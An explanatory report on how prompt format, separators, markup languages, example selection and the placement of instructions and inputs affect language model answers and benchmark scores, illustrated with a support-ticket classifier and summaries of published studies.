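# How prompt layout and the choice of examples change a language model's output

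## The parts of a prompt

A prompt is the input that a person or a program gives to a language model, the kind of AI system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It usually contains a request, and often also documents to work from, rules about the form of the answer, and a few solved cases to imitate. The model's answer depends on all of these, and also on details that a human reader would skip over, such as the order of the solved cases or the character that separates them. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the separating character, and scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, moved by 18.3 to 29.4 percentage points depending on the model.

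This is a practical problem for anyone who builds a prompt. It also affects anyone who reads a published score, because the score depends on both the model and the prompt.

### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about four characters, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Spaces and capitals can change how a word is encoded, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front of it may be represented differently.

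Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one of them, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer text. A whole answer is the result of many such steps. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, write the probability of a text *s* with tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ as a product:

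$$p(s) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(w_k \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{k-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. When the model produces an answer, those earlier tokens include the entire prompt, with its line breaks.

So the model receives no separate input for what the prompt means. If a builder replaces a line break with a semicolon, or moves a paragraph from the end to the beginning, a person reads the same request but the model computes its probabilities from a different input. Ideally the new probabilities would be almost the same as the old ones, and they may be, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

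### A ticket classifier

Suppose a software company wants to sort the messages that its customers send to the support desk. A small prompt for the job could look like this:

```
Assign each support ticket to one category: Billing, Technical or Account.
Answer with the category only.

Ticket: You charged me twice for March.
Category: Billing

Ticket: The app closes when I open a file.
Category: Technical

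Ticket: {ticket}
Category:
```

Only `{ticket}` changes from one customer to the next. It is a placeholder, a named gap to be filled in for each case, and the fixed text with its placeholders is called a template. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, treats a template as a function that takes a case and returns a finished prompt. *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025), a study of templates in real applications, defines one as static text plus dynamic placeholders. Google Cloud's *Prompt templates* puts single curly braces around the placeholder's name, while Anthropic's *Prompting tools* uses double ones. The braces never reach the model, because software replaces them along with the name.

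The other parts have names too, and unfortunately most of them have several.

| Part | In the ticket prompt | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The two opening sentences | Directive, task description |
| Example | A solved ticket together with its category | Demonstration, exemplar, shot |
| Separator | The blank line between one case and the next | Delimiter |
| Placeholder | `{ticket}` | Variable |
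| Test input | The unsolved ticket that takes the placeholder's place | Query |
| Answer label | The final "Category:" | – |

The answer label makes the prompt work as a piece of text to continue. After two tickets with a category each, and a third that stops at "Category:", the name of a category is a very likely continuation. (Papers on classification also use "label" for the answer itself. Here the possible answers are "categories", to keep the two apart.)

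The meaning of "prompt" has changed. Schulhoff and colleagues point out that an influential 2020 paper, in describing a translation task, used "prompt" only for the word to translate and called the rest the task description. Most later authors use it for the whole text, and it has that meaning in the rest of this report.

*Structured Prompting* (2022) gives a formal version of the procedure. Apply the template T to each solved case, join the results into one text Z, add the test input x in the same format, and choose the candidate answer c to which the model assigns the highest probability:

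$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in Y} \; P(c \mid Z \oplus T(x))$$

Y is the set of permitted answers, and ⊕ means joining two texts end to end. In the ticket prompt, Y has three members.

The ticket "I paid for the upgrade, but the export button is still grey" could reasonably go to two departments. Suppose the model assigns 0.47 to Billing, 0.45 to Technical and 0.08 to Account (invented numbers), so its answer is Billing. If a new separator moves 0.02 from Billing to Technical, the answer becomes Technical, although neither the ticket nor the instruction has changed. This is a prediction flip, a change in the model's answer to one test input when only the prompt's form changes. The same shift would not change the answer for a ticket with 0.95 on Billing. A prompt can therefore look stable on easy tickets and still be unreliable on doubtful ones.

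### The same prompt as a chat

The ticket prompt above is plain text, which suits a model that simply continues documents. Most current models expect a chat instead, and a chat prompt has at least two parts. The system prompt carries the standing instructions. The user message carries the request itself. For the ticket classifier, the system prompt would be:

```
Assign each support ticket to one category: Billing, Technical or Account.
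Answer with the category only.

Ticket: You charged me twice for March.
Category: Billing

Ticket: The app closes when I open a file.
Category: Technical
```

And the user message would be:

```
Ticket: {ticket}
Category:
```

OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, calls the builder's standing instructions the developer message, which takes priority over what the user writes. The guide compares the two to a function and its arguments. This fits the ticket classifier well, since the same rules apply to every ticket.

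A model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. The software that converts the messages into this sequence usually adds control tokens, which are markers that show where a message begins or ends and whose it is. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a popular library of open models, describes the conversion in detail. The recipe for the conversion is also called a template, but it comes with the model, and the builder of a prompt normally leaves it alone. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model but use different markers. According to Hugging Face, using the wrong markers would make performance drastically worse. The last marker in the sequence often opens the model's reply, and without it the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

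So the two versions of the ticket prompt are different inputs even though their words are identical. In plain text, the answer comes directly after "Category:". In the chat version, markers can come between them. A builder might want to restore the plain-text arrangement by starting the model's reply with "Category:", which is called prefilling. However, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* states that for Claude models from version 4.6 on, a request with a prefilled final reply returns an error. On those models, the label has to stay in the user message or be left out.

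Testing software also makes small changes to the prompt. By default, the benchmark tool lm-evaluation-harness puts a space between the prompt and the answer, but the tool's *Chat Templates* specifies an empty string instead when the user turns on chat formatting. Someone who compares a plain-text score with a chat score on the same questions is comparing two formats, even if unintentionally.

### Learning from examples

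The ticket prompt has two examples, so it is a few-shot prompt. With only one example it would be one-shot, and with just the instruction it would be zero-shot. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, did much to popularize these terms. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly zero-shot, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many examples as the researchers chose to fit in.

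In-context learning is doing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns an input into probabilities. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which changes the weights and typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, according to Brown and colleagues. Once the company deletes its two solved tickets from the prompt, they no longer affect the model's output.

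"Learning" may not be the right word. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model picks up a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in training. Schulhoff and colleagues call the word misleading, because the examples may only specify which task the builder wants. This seems plausible for the ticket classifier. A capable model can surely tell a double charge from a crash without help, and the examples mostly show how this company defines its categories and what form the answer should take. For an invented code or an in-house filing system, the model would have to rely more on the examples.

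How many examples fit depends on the context window, the limit on the number of tokens a model can handle at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, and Brown and colleagues found that 10 to 100 examples would typically fit. OpenAI now describes windows from the low hundreds of thousands of tokens up to a million. At four characters per token, the first solved ticket in the prompt above takes about 15 tokens. GPT-3's window could have held more than 130 tickets of that length, and a million-token window could hold more than 60,000, though real tickets are longer. Many-shot prompting uses this room to include anything from dozens to thousands of examples, though *AdapShot* (2026) puts the typical number at hundreds to thousands.

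### Candidate pool and embeddings

A builder draws the examples from a set of solved cases, the candidate pool, which Luo and colleagues call the retrieval corpus. For the ticket classifier, the pool might be 200 old tickets that the support staff have already sorted. The builder can pick two by hand and show them with every new ticket, or have software pick a new pair to suit each one.

Picking to suit the ticket requires some way to measure how alike two texts are, and the common way is to use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model whose training gives similar texts nearby lists. The lists are long: 1,536 numbers by default for the smaller of the two current models in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, and 3,072 for the larger. To compare two embeddings **a** and **b**, most builders compute their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between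 them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so the denominator is 1 and only the numerator has to be computed. Nearest-neighbour retrieval picks the cases in the pool whose embeddings are most similar to the test input's and uses them as examples.

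### What the builder has to decide

With these parts in hand, the builder of the ticket classifier faces six choices, roughly in this order.

1. **Surface format.** "Ticket:" could be "Message:" or a pair of tags, and the blank line between cases could be a row of hashes.
2. **Placement.** The instruction could come after the examples instead of before them. In a chat, the examples could go in the system prompt or in the user message.
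3. **Which examples.** The prompt above has no Account ticket at all. The builder may want one, or may prefer whichever old tickets are closest to the new one.
4. **How many.** Two examples are cheap. Two hundred cost more to process with every ticket and may or may not sort the tickets better.
5. **What order.** Billing comes first at the moment, and Technical stands nearest to the answer.
6. **How to score the answer.** A scoring rule is the procedure that turns a model's output into right or wrong. If the model writes "This is a billing issue", a rule that demands the exact word "Billing" and nothing else marks it wrong, while a rule that looks for the word anywhere and ignores capitals marks it right.

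Schulhoff and colleagues give a more detailed list for the examples alone, which adds how balanced the answers are and whether they are correct.

A pool of 200 tickets yields 39,800 ordered pairs of examples. Combining each pair with the 30 separators that Su and colleagues tried gives 1,194,000 versions of this one small prompt, all with the same question. Rather than run them all, builders try a few and keep the one that does best, or combine the predictions from several templates into one answer (a template ensemble). Su and colleagues observe that published evaluations commonly use one fixed template. The spread is the best score minus the worst across a set of templates with the same meaning, and readers can't tell from a single published score where in that spread it lies.

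## Choosing labels, separators and markup

In the ticket prompt, a colon follows each label and a line break separates the message from its category. The builder could also have put the labels in capitals or used a dash. Most people would pick whatever looks tidy. For a long time researchers did the same, and they rarely described the format of their prompts in papers because they assumed it made little difference. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption, and much of the later work starts from its measurement.

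### A grammar of equivalent formats

Sclar and colleagues built a tool called FormatSpread to generate many prompt formats that look different but mean the same, and to find the best and worst of them without testing every one in full.

The formats come from a grammar, a set of rules for building them. The smallest useful unit is a field, which consists of a descriptor such as "Ticket", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a gap for the text:

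$$B_1(d, s, f) := f(d)\; s\; \langle\text{text}\rangle$$

Here *d* is the descriptor, *s* is the separator, and *f* is a function that changes only the descriptor's capitalization. Another rule joins several fields by putting the same string, such as a line break or a pair of vertical bars, between them.

A further rule covers numbered lists, such as the options of a multiple-choice question. It can turn A, B, C into 1, 2, 3 or into Roman numerals, and (A) into [A]. For the ticket classifier, the grammar would treat this format:

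```
Ticket: {ticket}
Category: {category}
```

as equivalent to this one:

```
TICKET:: {ticket} || CATEGORY:: {category}
```

Two formats count as equivalent only if they apply the same rules to the same descriptors. Replacing "Ticket:" with "Message:" is therefore not allowed, since a synonym might shift the meaning. Other restrictions limit the formats to ones a sensible person might type, with none designed to break the model. For instance, a label can't have a line break after it if the fields share a line, and if the options change from A and B to I and II, an instruction that mentions them changes too.

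### Searching for the best and the worst

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 test inputs each would take 320,000 runs of the model. Sclar and colleagues treat the search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which slot machines to play without knowing their odds. Each format is a machine, and each play tests that format on a small batch of inputs.

For every format, FormatSpread keeps a Beta distribution, a curve over the accuracies that the format might have. The curve is wide while there are few results and narrows as they come in. After *S* correct answers in *N* tests it is Beta(α + *S*, β + *N* − *S*), where α and β express a starting guess based on the accuracy of the task's original format. The search method, Thompson sampling, repeats three steps:

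1. Draw one accuracy at random from each format's curve.
2. Test the format with the highest draw on the next batch.
3. Update that format's curve with the results.

The method keeps a curve of likely accuracies for each format, draws a random value from each curve, and tests the format with the highest draw. A format with poor early results seldom has the highest draw, so it uses few runs. One with hardly any results still has a wide curve, so it sometimes has the highest draw and gets tested. The method spends half the runs finding the best format, then the other half finding the worst by testing the format with the lowest draw, keeping the earlier results. With 51,200 runs over 320 formats, it estimated the spread, which is the accuracy gap between the best and worst formats, to within 1 point. Dividing the same runs equally, 160 to a format, came within 4 points.

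### What FormatSpread found

The test covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks from a public collection, with the choice and order of examples held fixed. Over 10 random formats per task, the median spread between the best and worst format was 7.5 accuracy points across several models from LLaMA-2 and Falcon, two open families from 2023. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. The largest spread was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, which has 13 billion weights. Ten formats give only a lower bound on the spread, because an eleventh might score above or below all ten.

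Across 320 formats, GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had a median spread of 6.4 points between its best and worst formats on each task, and a maximum of 56. LLaMA-2-70B had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 87.6. The median is closer to what a builder should expect, though people usually quote the maximum.

Some of the single changes are still hard to believe.

| Change to the format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
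|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Remove the space after a double colon | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| Labels from capitals to lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| Labels from title case to capitals | 37.2% | 44.1% |

The colon result comes from a task with four possible answers, where blind guessing would score 25%. At 4.3%, the model did much worse than guessing because it ranked a wrong answer first nearly every time. The direction of the effect also varies. Under a scoring rule that matches the start of the model's text, Sclar and colleagues report that the format with colons did better than the same alternative, 61.2% to 33.2%. Capitals lower accuracy in one row of the table and raise it in another.

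These are chosen examples, of course. In a random sample of single changes, 11% moved accuracy by 5 points or more.

Sclar and colleagues changed a prompt's format twice in a row, one element at a time, and checked whether accuracy kept moving in the same direction. They repeated this hundreds of times per task. Accuracy kept rising or kept falling in about 33% of cases, which is how often three numbers in random order would do the same. Someone who removes a colon and sees a gain therefore has no reason to expect a further gain from removing the next one.

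All of these models are old, and nobody would choose them for a new product today.

### Plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML

FormatSpread changes details within one style of prompt. A builder can also change the style altogether, by writing the whole prompt in a markup language: Markdown, which marks headings with hash signs; JSON, which wraps everything in braces and quotation marks; or YAML, which uses indented lines of names and values. He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, put identical content into these three and into plain text, and ran four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on it. The table gives the best and worst format for three of the versions. (The fourth, a GPT-3.5 with a longer context window, behaved almost exactly like the other GPT-3.5.)

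| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | JSON 59.7, Markdown 50.0 | Markdown 81.3, JSON 77.8 | Markdown 81.2, JSON 73.9 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | JSON 59.8, plain text 40.2 | plain text 76.2, JSON 22.0 | Markdown 86.6, plain text 82.9 |
| NER Finance (finding names) | plain text 37.2, YAML 24.6 | YAML 53.2, plain text 47.2 | YAML 53.8, plain text 49.3 |
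| Translating C# code to Java | JSON 77.5, plain text 68.8 | JSON 75.0, plain text 67.9 | JSON 83.1, plain text 68.1 |

No column has a single winner. On MMLU, JSON was the best format for GPT-3.5 and the worst for both versions of GPT-4.

He and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to the format. Their figures support this on MMLU and on finding names, but not on every task. On the translation task, GPT-4 Turbo's score changed by 15.0 points with the format, compared with 8.7 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's 54-point gap on HumanEval is the largest in the study. GPT-4 solves three quarters of those problems when the prompt is in plain text and can surely still program when the prompt is in JSON, so the gap may well come from the form of its output rather than the quality of its code.

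Accuracy also understates how much the output changes. On MMLU, 16% of GPT-3.5's responses were identical under Markdown and JSON. GPT-4 gave identical responses more than half the time between any two formats.

### The character between examples

In the 2025 separator study by Su and colleagues, the large swings on MMLU came from open models of 7 to 9 billion weights. The larger Llama-3.1-70B still had a spread of 16.1 points on MMLU, compared with 18.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test of common sense, the 70B model's spread was 40 points, wider than the 8B model's 29.1.

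OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to do even worse, scoring 78.6% on MMLU with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?". But its average over all 30 characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The question mark is thus an outlier, more than four standard deviations below the average, and most of the other scores must be much closer together. The 45.6-point gap mostly reflects this one character, which few builders would choose to separate questions.

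The effect also depends heavily on the task. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, changing the separator moved Qwen2.5-7B's score by 1.8 points and Llama-3.1-70B's by 2.6. The effect was much larger on Banking77, a collection of bank customers' queries similar to the ticket classifier's task. Llama-3.1-8B got as few as 20% right with a space between examples and as many as 80% with a line break. However, Su and colleagues had replaced the category names with codes such as "class_00", so the model could learn what the categories meant only from the examples. Names like "Billing" carry meaning that a model can use even when it doesn't detect where one example ends, so the choice of separator would probably affect the ticket classifier less.

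Su and colleagues also added one line to the prompt that names the separator. Averaged over the separators, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's score on the common-sense test from 29.9% to 57.8%. Gains elsewhere were often only a few points, but the line is easy to add. Without it, a line break and an exclamation mark were the best general-purpose separators.

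### How large the effect is now

The best recent figures for strong models come from *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026). McMillan described a database in YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON (a compact notation designed for language models) and had 11 models look up what they needed in these files and write database queries.

| Model | Best format | Worst format | Spread in points |
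|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | JSON | Markdown, TOON | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | JSON | TOON | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | YAML | Markdown | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Markdown | TOON | 10.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | YAML | Markdown | 12.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Markdown | JSON | 20.1 |

Averaged over all 11 models, the format made no statistically significant difference, but effects on individual models cancel out in that average. Markdown was the worst format for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the best for Llama 4 Maverick. The gaps of 2 to 5 points in the top three rows could easily be chance, because the study's 8,401 main runs include at most about 190 for each pair of model and format. At an accuracy of 85%, that gives a standard error of roughly 2.6 points.

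Other tests with sensible formats also found little difference. *Questionnaire meets LLM* (2025) compared six ways of presenting survey data to GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It found no single best one, and plain text was competitive with HTML, JSON and XML. Early experiments for *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) found no notable difference between separating list items with commas, semicolons or vertical bars.

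Small models vary widely in how sensitive they are to the prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured ten models of 1 to 8 billion weights under changes of surface form, order, examples and framing. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the spread between best and worst accuracy was 2.8 points for Qwen-2.5-3B and 91.6 points for a 7-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. Size was a poor guide to the spread, which was 20.2 points for a 1-billion-weight Llama. The 91.6 figure is somewhat suspect because it requires a worst accuracy below 9%, when random guessing would score about 50%. A model that does the task well under one prompt is unlikely to get more than nine in ten reviews wrong under another, so it is more likely that the scoring rule couldn't read the form of its answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that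 rigid scoring accounts for much of the sensitivity reported in the literature.

White space can also affect how well a model solves problems. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested short cues on Olmo-3-7B, a base model, meaning one without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The model solved 41.5% of a set of mathematics problems with no cue, 76.6% with a full stop and a blank line, and 26.2% with a full stop and a single line break. Its answers averaged 4,779 tokens with no cue, 6,488 with the blank line and 3,528 with the single line break. Apparently the blank line made the model more likely to write a long worked solution, which raised its score.

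Developers now train models to reduce this dependence. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), the scores of early versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron models varied by as much as 15 points between phrasings of the same question. Adding varied prompts to the training data roughly halved the variation.

Requiring markup in the answer can lower a model's scores. A developer can ask for JSON, or can have software block every token that would break JSON's rules. On grade-school arithmetic problems, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that asking for JSON lowered scores only slightly or even raised them. Blocking tokens lowered scores by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and by 25.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B.

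For the strongest models in these tests, the choice among ordinary formats changes scores by a few points at most, and possibly not at all. For small and open models, it can still change them by ten or twenty points. This conclusion rests on few measurements. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still relies on figures from 2024, and even GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are about a year old.

### Two accounts of the cause

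These findings don't explain why a colon should matter. Sclar and colleagues found a clue in LLaMA-2-7B. A simple classifier could tell which of ten formats a prompt had used, with at least 98% accuracy, from the model's internal state just before it began to answer. The model evidently retains information about the format after reading the question. Two papers from 2026 attempt a fuller explanation.

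Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look at how a difference in format travels through the model. A language model consists of layers, and each one turns a long list of numbers, the hidden state, into another. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the hidden states that two prompts with the same meaning produce at some layer, and *y* the correct next token. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line, gives

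$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top} (h_1 - h_0)$$

The gradient ∇ measures how fast the log probability of *y* changes as the hidden state changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side can't be larger in size than

$$\|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|$$

If this product is close to zero, the two prompts must give nearly the same answer. Liu and Chu measured both factors for 12 templates on 11 models with at most 4 billion weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient shrank from layer to layer, but the distance between the hidden states grew from almost 0 to about 70, and the product grew with it. An image classifier they examined for comparison pulled pictures of the same class together through most of its layers. Their explanation is that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart when they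 should bring them together.

The support for this explanation is weaker than it looks. A high upper bound allows a large difference in the answer but doesn't cause one. The straight-line approximation holds for small distances, and 70 may not be small. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven. For the images, Liu and Chu first scaled every list of numbers to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 shows that they didn't do this for the language models. Hidden states in language models commonly grow in length from layer to layer, which may account for some of the pushing apart.

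Liu and Chu also forced the difference between the hidden states to zero at a chosen layer, and the sensitivity fell. This shows that the effect passes through the hidden states, which is nearly inevitable in a network that computes everything from them. A more useful finding is that, within a family of models, a higher bound goes with greater sensitivity of the answers. The analysis describes where the difference grows, but it remains an open question why training leaves a model that way or why one separator does worse than another.

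Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, take the model's score apart by words. An interaction is the contribution that a group of words makes jointly, beyond what its smaller parts contribute. For a group *S* it is

$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |S'|}\, v(x_{S'})$$

where *v* is the model's score for the correct answer (the logarithm of its odds) when only the words in *S′* are visible and the rest are masked. For "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, this means the score with both words, minus the score with "green" alone, minus the score with "hand" alone, plus the score with neither.

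Qin and colleagues computed interactions, the joint contributions of groups of words to a model's output, for 50 open models under templates that differed only in details like capitals and separators. When a model was asked which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template turned its correct answer into a wrong one. The joint contribution of "lay" and "eggs" only fell from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. In the cases they examined closely, 60% to 80% of the important interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the format had no effect.

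Lower sensitivity was associated with training on instructions, larger size within a model family, at least one example in the prompt, and a dense design, in which every computation uses all the weights. (A mixture of experts sends each token through only some of them.) McMillan's results fit the pattern for dense models, though a sample of five open models proves little. Four of the five are mixtures of experts, and the dense one, Qwen3-32B, had the smallest spread.

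In all four cases, most of the improvement came from interactions among few words, while those among many words stayed unstable. Qin and colleagues present this as the common mechanism. But the decomposition is an identity that holds for any model, so it describes the output in finer detail but doesn't explain what produced it. Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because an interaction among nine words adds and subtracts 512 separate scores, and small shifts in each can add up. The account describes instability better than accuracy scores do, and the four factors are useful to know when choosing a model, but it doesn't explain why capital letters in a template should disrupt how a model interprets "NOT".

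### Choosing a format in practice

Neither account lets a builder predict which format will work, so the builder has to try several. Testing six plausible formats on the 198 sorted tickets that aren't already in the ticket classifier's prompt takes only 1,188 runs. The six should differ substantially, for example two plain-text versions with different separators, one each in Markdown, JSON and YAML, and one with tags. Because accuracy doesn't change smoothly between similar formats, trying six very different ones will probably find a better one than making six successive tweaks to the first.

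At 90% accuracy, the standard error on 198 tickets is about 2 points. If the six formats score within a few points of each other, the test hasn't shown which is best, and the builder can choose on other grounds. A separator that never occurs inside a customer's message is safer than one that does, and naming it in the prompt takes only one line.

Cost is another reason to choose one format over another. *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open model family, was trained on descriptions of software tools in JSON, XML and Markdown, and uses Markdown by default because it took about 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON. Compact notation doesn't always save money, so builders should count the tokens used over the whole task. In McMillan's experiments, TOON files were about 25% smaller than YAML ones but led the models to use 38% more tokens, partly because some models repeatedly searched the unfamiliar files with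 the wrong patterns.

Sclar and colleagues consider it legitimate for someone building a system to settle on one format that works well enough. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods for making results depend less on the format. No label, separator or markup language has proved best everywhere, and a format that outperforms others on one model often does worse than them on another. The differences are sometimes large enough to reverse a ranking of models. If the company replaces the model behind its ticket classifier, it should run the 1,188 tests again.

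## Placing the instruction, the input and the examples

A builder can change the order of a prompt's parts as well as its labels and separators. In the ticket prompt, the instruction comes first, then the examples, then the new ticket, and most people would write it that way without much thought.

### Where developers put the placeholders

Mao and colleagues studied the prompt templates developers use in practice. They collected prompts from public code on GitHub, kept those from projects with at least five stars and an update in the past year, and removed duplicates, which left 2,163 templates. They then sorted the placeholders in these templates into four types, mostly using GPT-4o.

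| Type of placeholder | Typical name | Share of templates |
|---|---|---|
| Main text to work on | `{document}` | 50.9% |
| Settings and short phrases | `{language}` | 43.4% |
| The user's question | `{question}` | 24.5% |
| Background information | `{chat_history}` | 19.5% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one template can contain several types. They are also approximate, since people checked 80 cases and found that 81% were sorted correctly.

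Mao and colleagues cut each template into thirds by length to see where developers put the placeholders. About 60% of user questions come in the last third, while documents and other main texts are split more evenly between the beginning and the end. The instruction usually comes early, and it comes first with a probability of 0.65. Developers therefore agree more on where to put the instruction and the question than on where to put the document.

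### Document first or instruction first

Suppose the software company also wants a model to answer customers' questions from its product manual. One layout starts with the instruction:

```
Answer the customer's question from the manual.
Use at most three sentences and name the page.

Manual: {document}

Question: {question}
```

The other starts with the manual:

```
Manual: {document}

Answer the customer's question from the manual.
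Use at most three sentences and name the page.

Question: {question}
```

Mao and colleagues compared these two orders on Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, using questions on subjects such as medicine and code, and documents of varying length. People gave each answer two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how well it followed the developer's instruction and one for how well it dealt with the user's question.

| Rating | Layout | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
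|---|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction | Instruction first | 3.72 | 4.26 |
| | Document first | 4.63 | 4.60 |
| Answering the question | Instruction first | 4.52 | 4.61 |
| | Document first | 4.84 | 4.70 |

The question came last in both layouts, and ratings of how well the model answered it changed much less than ratings of how well it followed the instruction. The difference between layouts in following the instruction grew as the documents got longer. In one case, the document was a long description of skin cancer, and the instruction asked for a curious fact and a relevant fact along with the answer. The model gave both facts, each about skin cancer, when the document came first, but when the instruction came first it gave a curious fact about skin in general and left out the relevant fact.

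This evidence is useful but limited to human ratings of two models from 2024 on one type of task. The test also doesn't separate the benefit of placing the instruction late from the benefit of placing it next to the question. A third layout, with the instruction both before and after the document, would have been worth including.

### When the input is short

Position can also matter in prompts without a long document. *Do Prompt Positions Really Matter?* (Mao, Middleton and Niranjan, 2023) tested placing a prompt's fixed text before the input, after it, or on both sides. On ten hard reasoning tasks without examples, the average spread across these positions ranged from 5.5 to 11.8 points, depending on the model. The spread reached 38 points on one task, recommending a film. No position was best on every task, and the best one for a task often changed when the prompt included examples.

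Training on instructions didn't reliably reduce the spread. LLaMA-13B had an average spread of 10.0 points, and an instruction-trained version had 11.8. But the instruction-trained models had little or no spread on a film-review task they had been trained on, which suggests that position matters less on a task the model knows well. These models are all very old now, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

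The effect still exists in small models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* tested five models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on two tasks with short inputs, classifying news items and judging film reviews. One prompt gave the instruction and the list of categories first, then the input, then a request for the answer. For every model and both tasks, accuracy with this prompt was 6.1 to 47.1 points lower than the average for three other prompts. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.7% to 27.6% on the news items, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four categories. On two benchmarks with longer questions, the same change moved accuracy by at most 6.3 points in either direction. This may be because a single sentence far from its instruction could be either text to classify or text to continue, while a long question makes its purpose clear.

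This result may not apply to the ticket classifier, even though its instruction also comes before a short input. The prompts in this test differed in wording as well as order. In the multiple-choice templates, which follow the same scheme, one of the three better prompts has no explicit instruction. Mistral-7B's 43.4% on the film reviews is also worse than guessing, so scoring may again be part of the problem. The ticket prompt also includes two solved tickets that show what to do with a ticket, which would probably prevent most of the loss.

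### Why the order can matter

Most language models use causal attention, which means that when they process a token, they can draw on the tokens before it but not those after it. Ok and Lee (2026) argue in *Lost in the Prompt Order* that this explains a large effect of order in reading-comprehension tests, where each prompt has a passage, a question and four options. Across 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights, average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last. This is surprising because the passage is closest to the answer when it comes last.

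Ok and Lee tested three explanations:

- **The order is unfamiliar.** Instruction data mostly puts the passage first, so models trained on it should have a larger gap. In nine matched pairs of models, the gap was nearly the same with and without that training. Adding five examples in the unusual order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points.
- **The model loses track of the options.** When asked to repeat the options, the models did so at least as accurately with the passage last.
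- **Causal attention.** If the options come before the passage, the model's internal states for the options can't reflect what the passage says. It has to compare options and passage in one step at the very end. Older models such as BERT, in which every token can draw on every other, had practically no gap.

When the passage came before the options, which is the order that normally works well, blocking the options from drawing on the passage cut accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5%. When the options came first, replacing the model's internal states for the options with those from the good order raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points, more than half of the gap between the two orders. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering cut the gap from 14.7 points to 7.5.

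Causal attention clearly seems to be a large part of the cause, but probably not all of it. Accuracy was 12 points lower with blocking than with the passage placed last, so blocking must have disrupted something else as well. Replacing the states recovered less than half of the gap.

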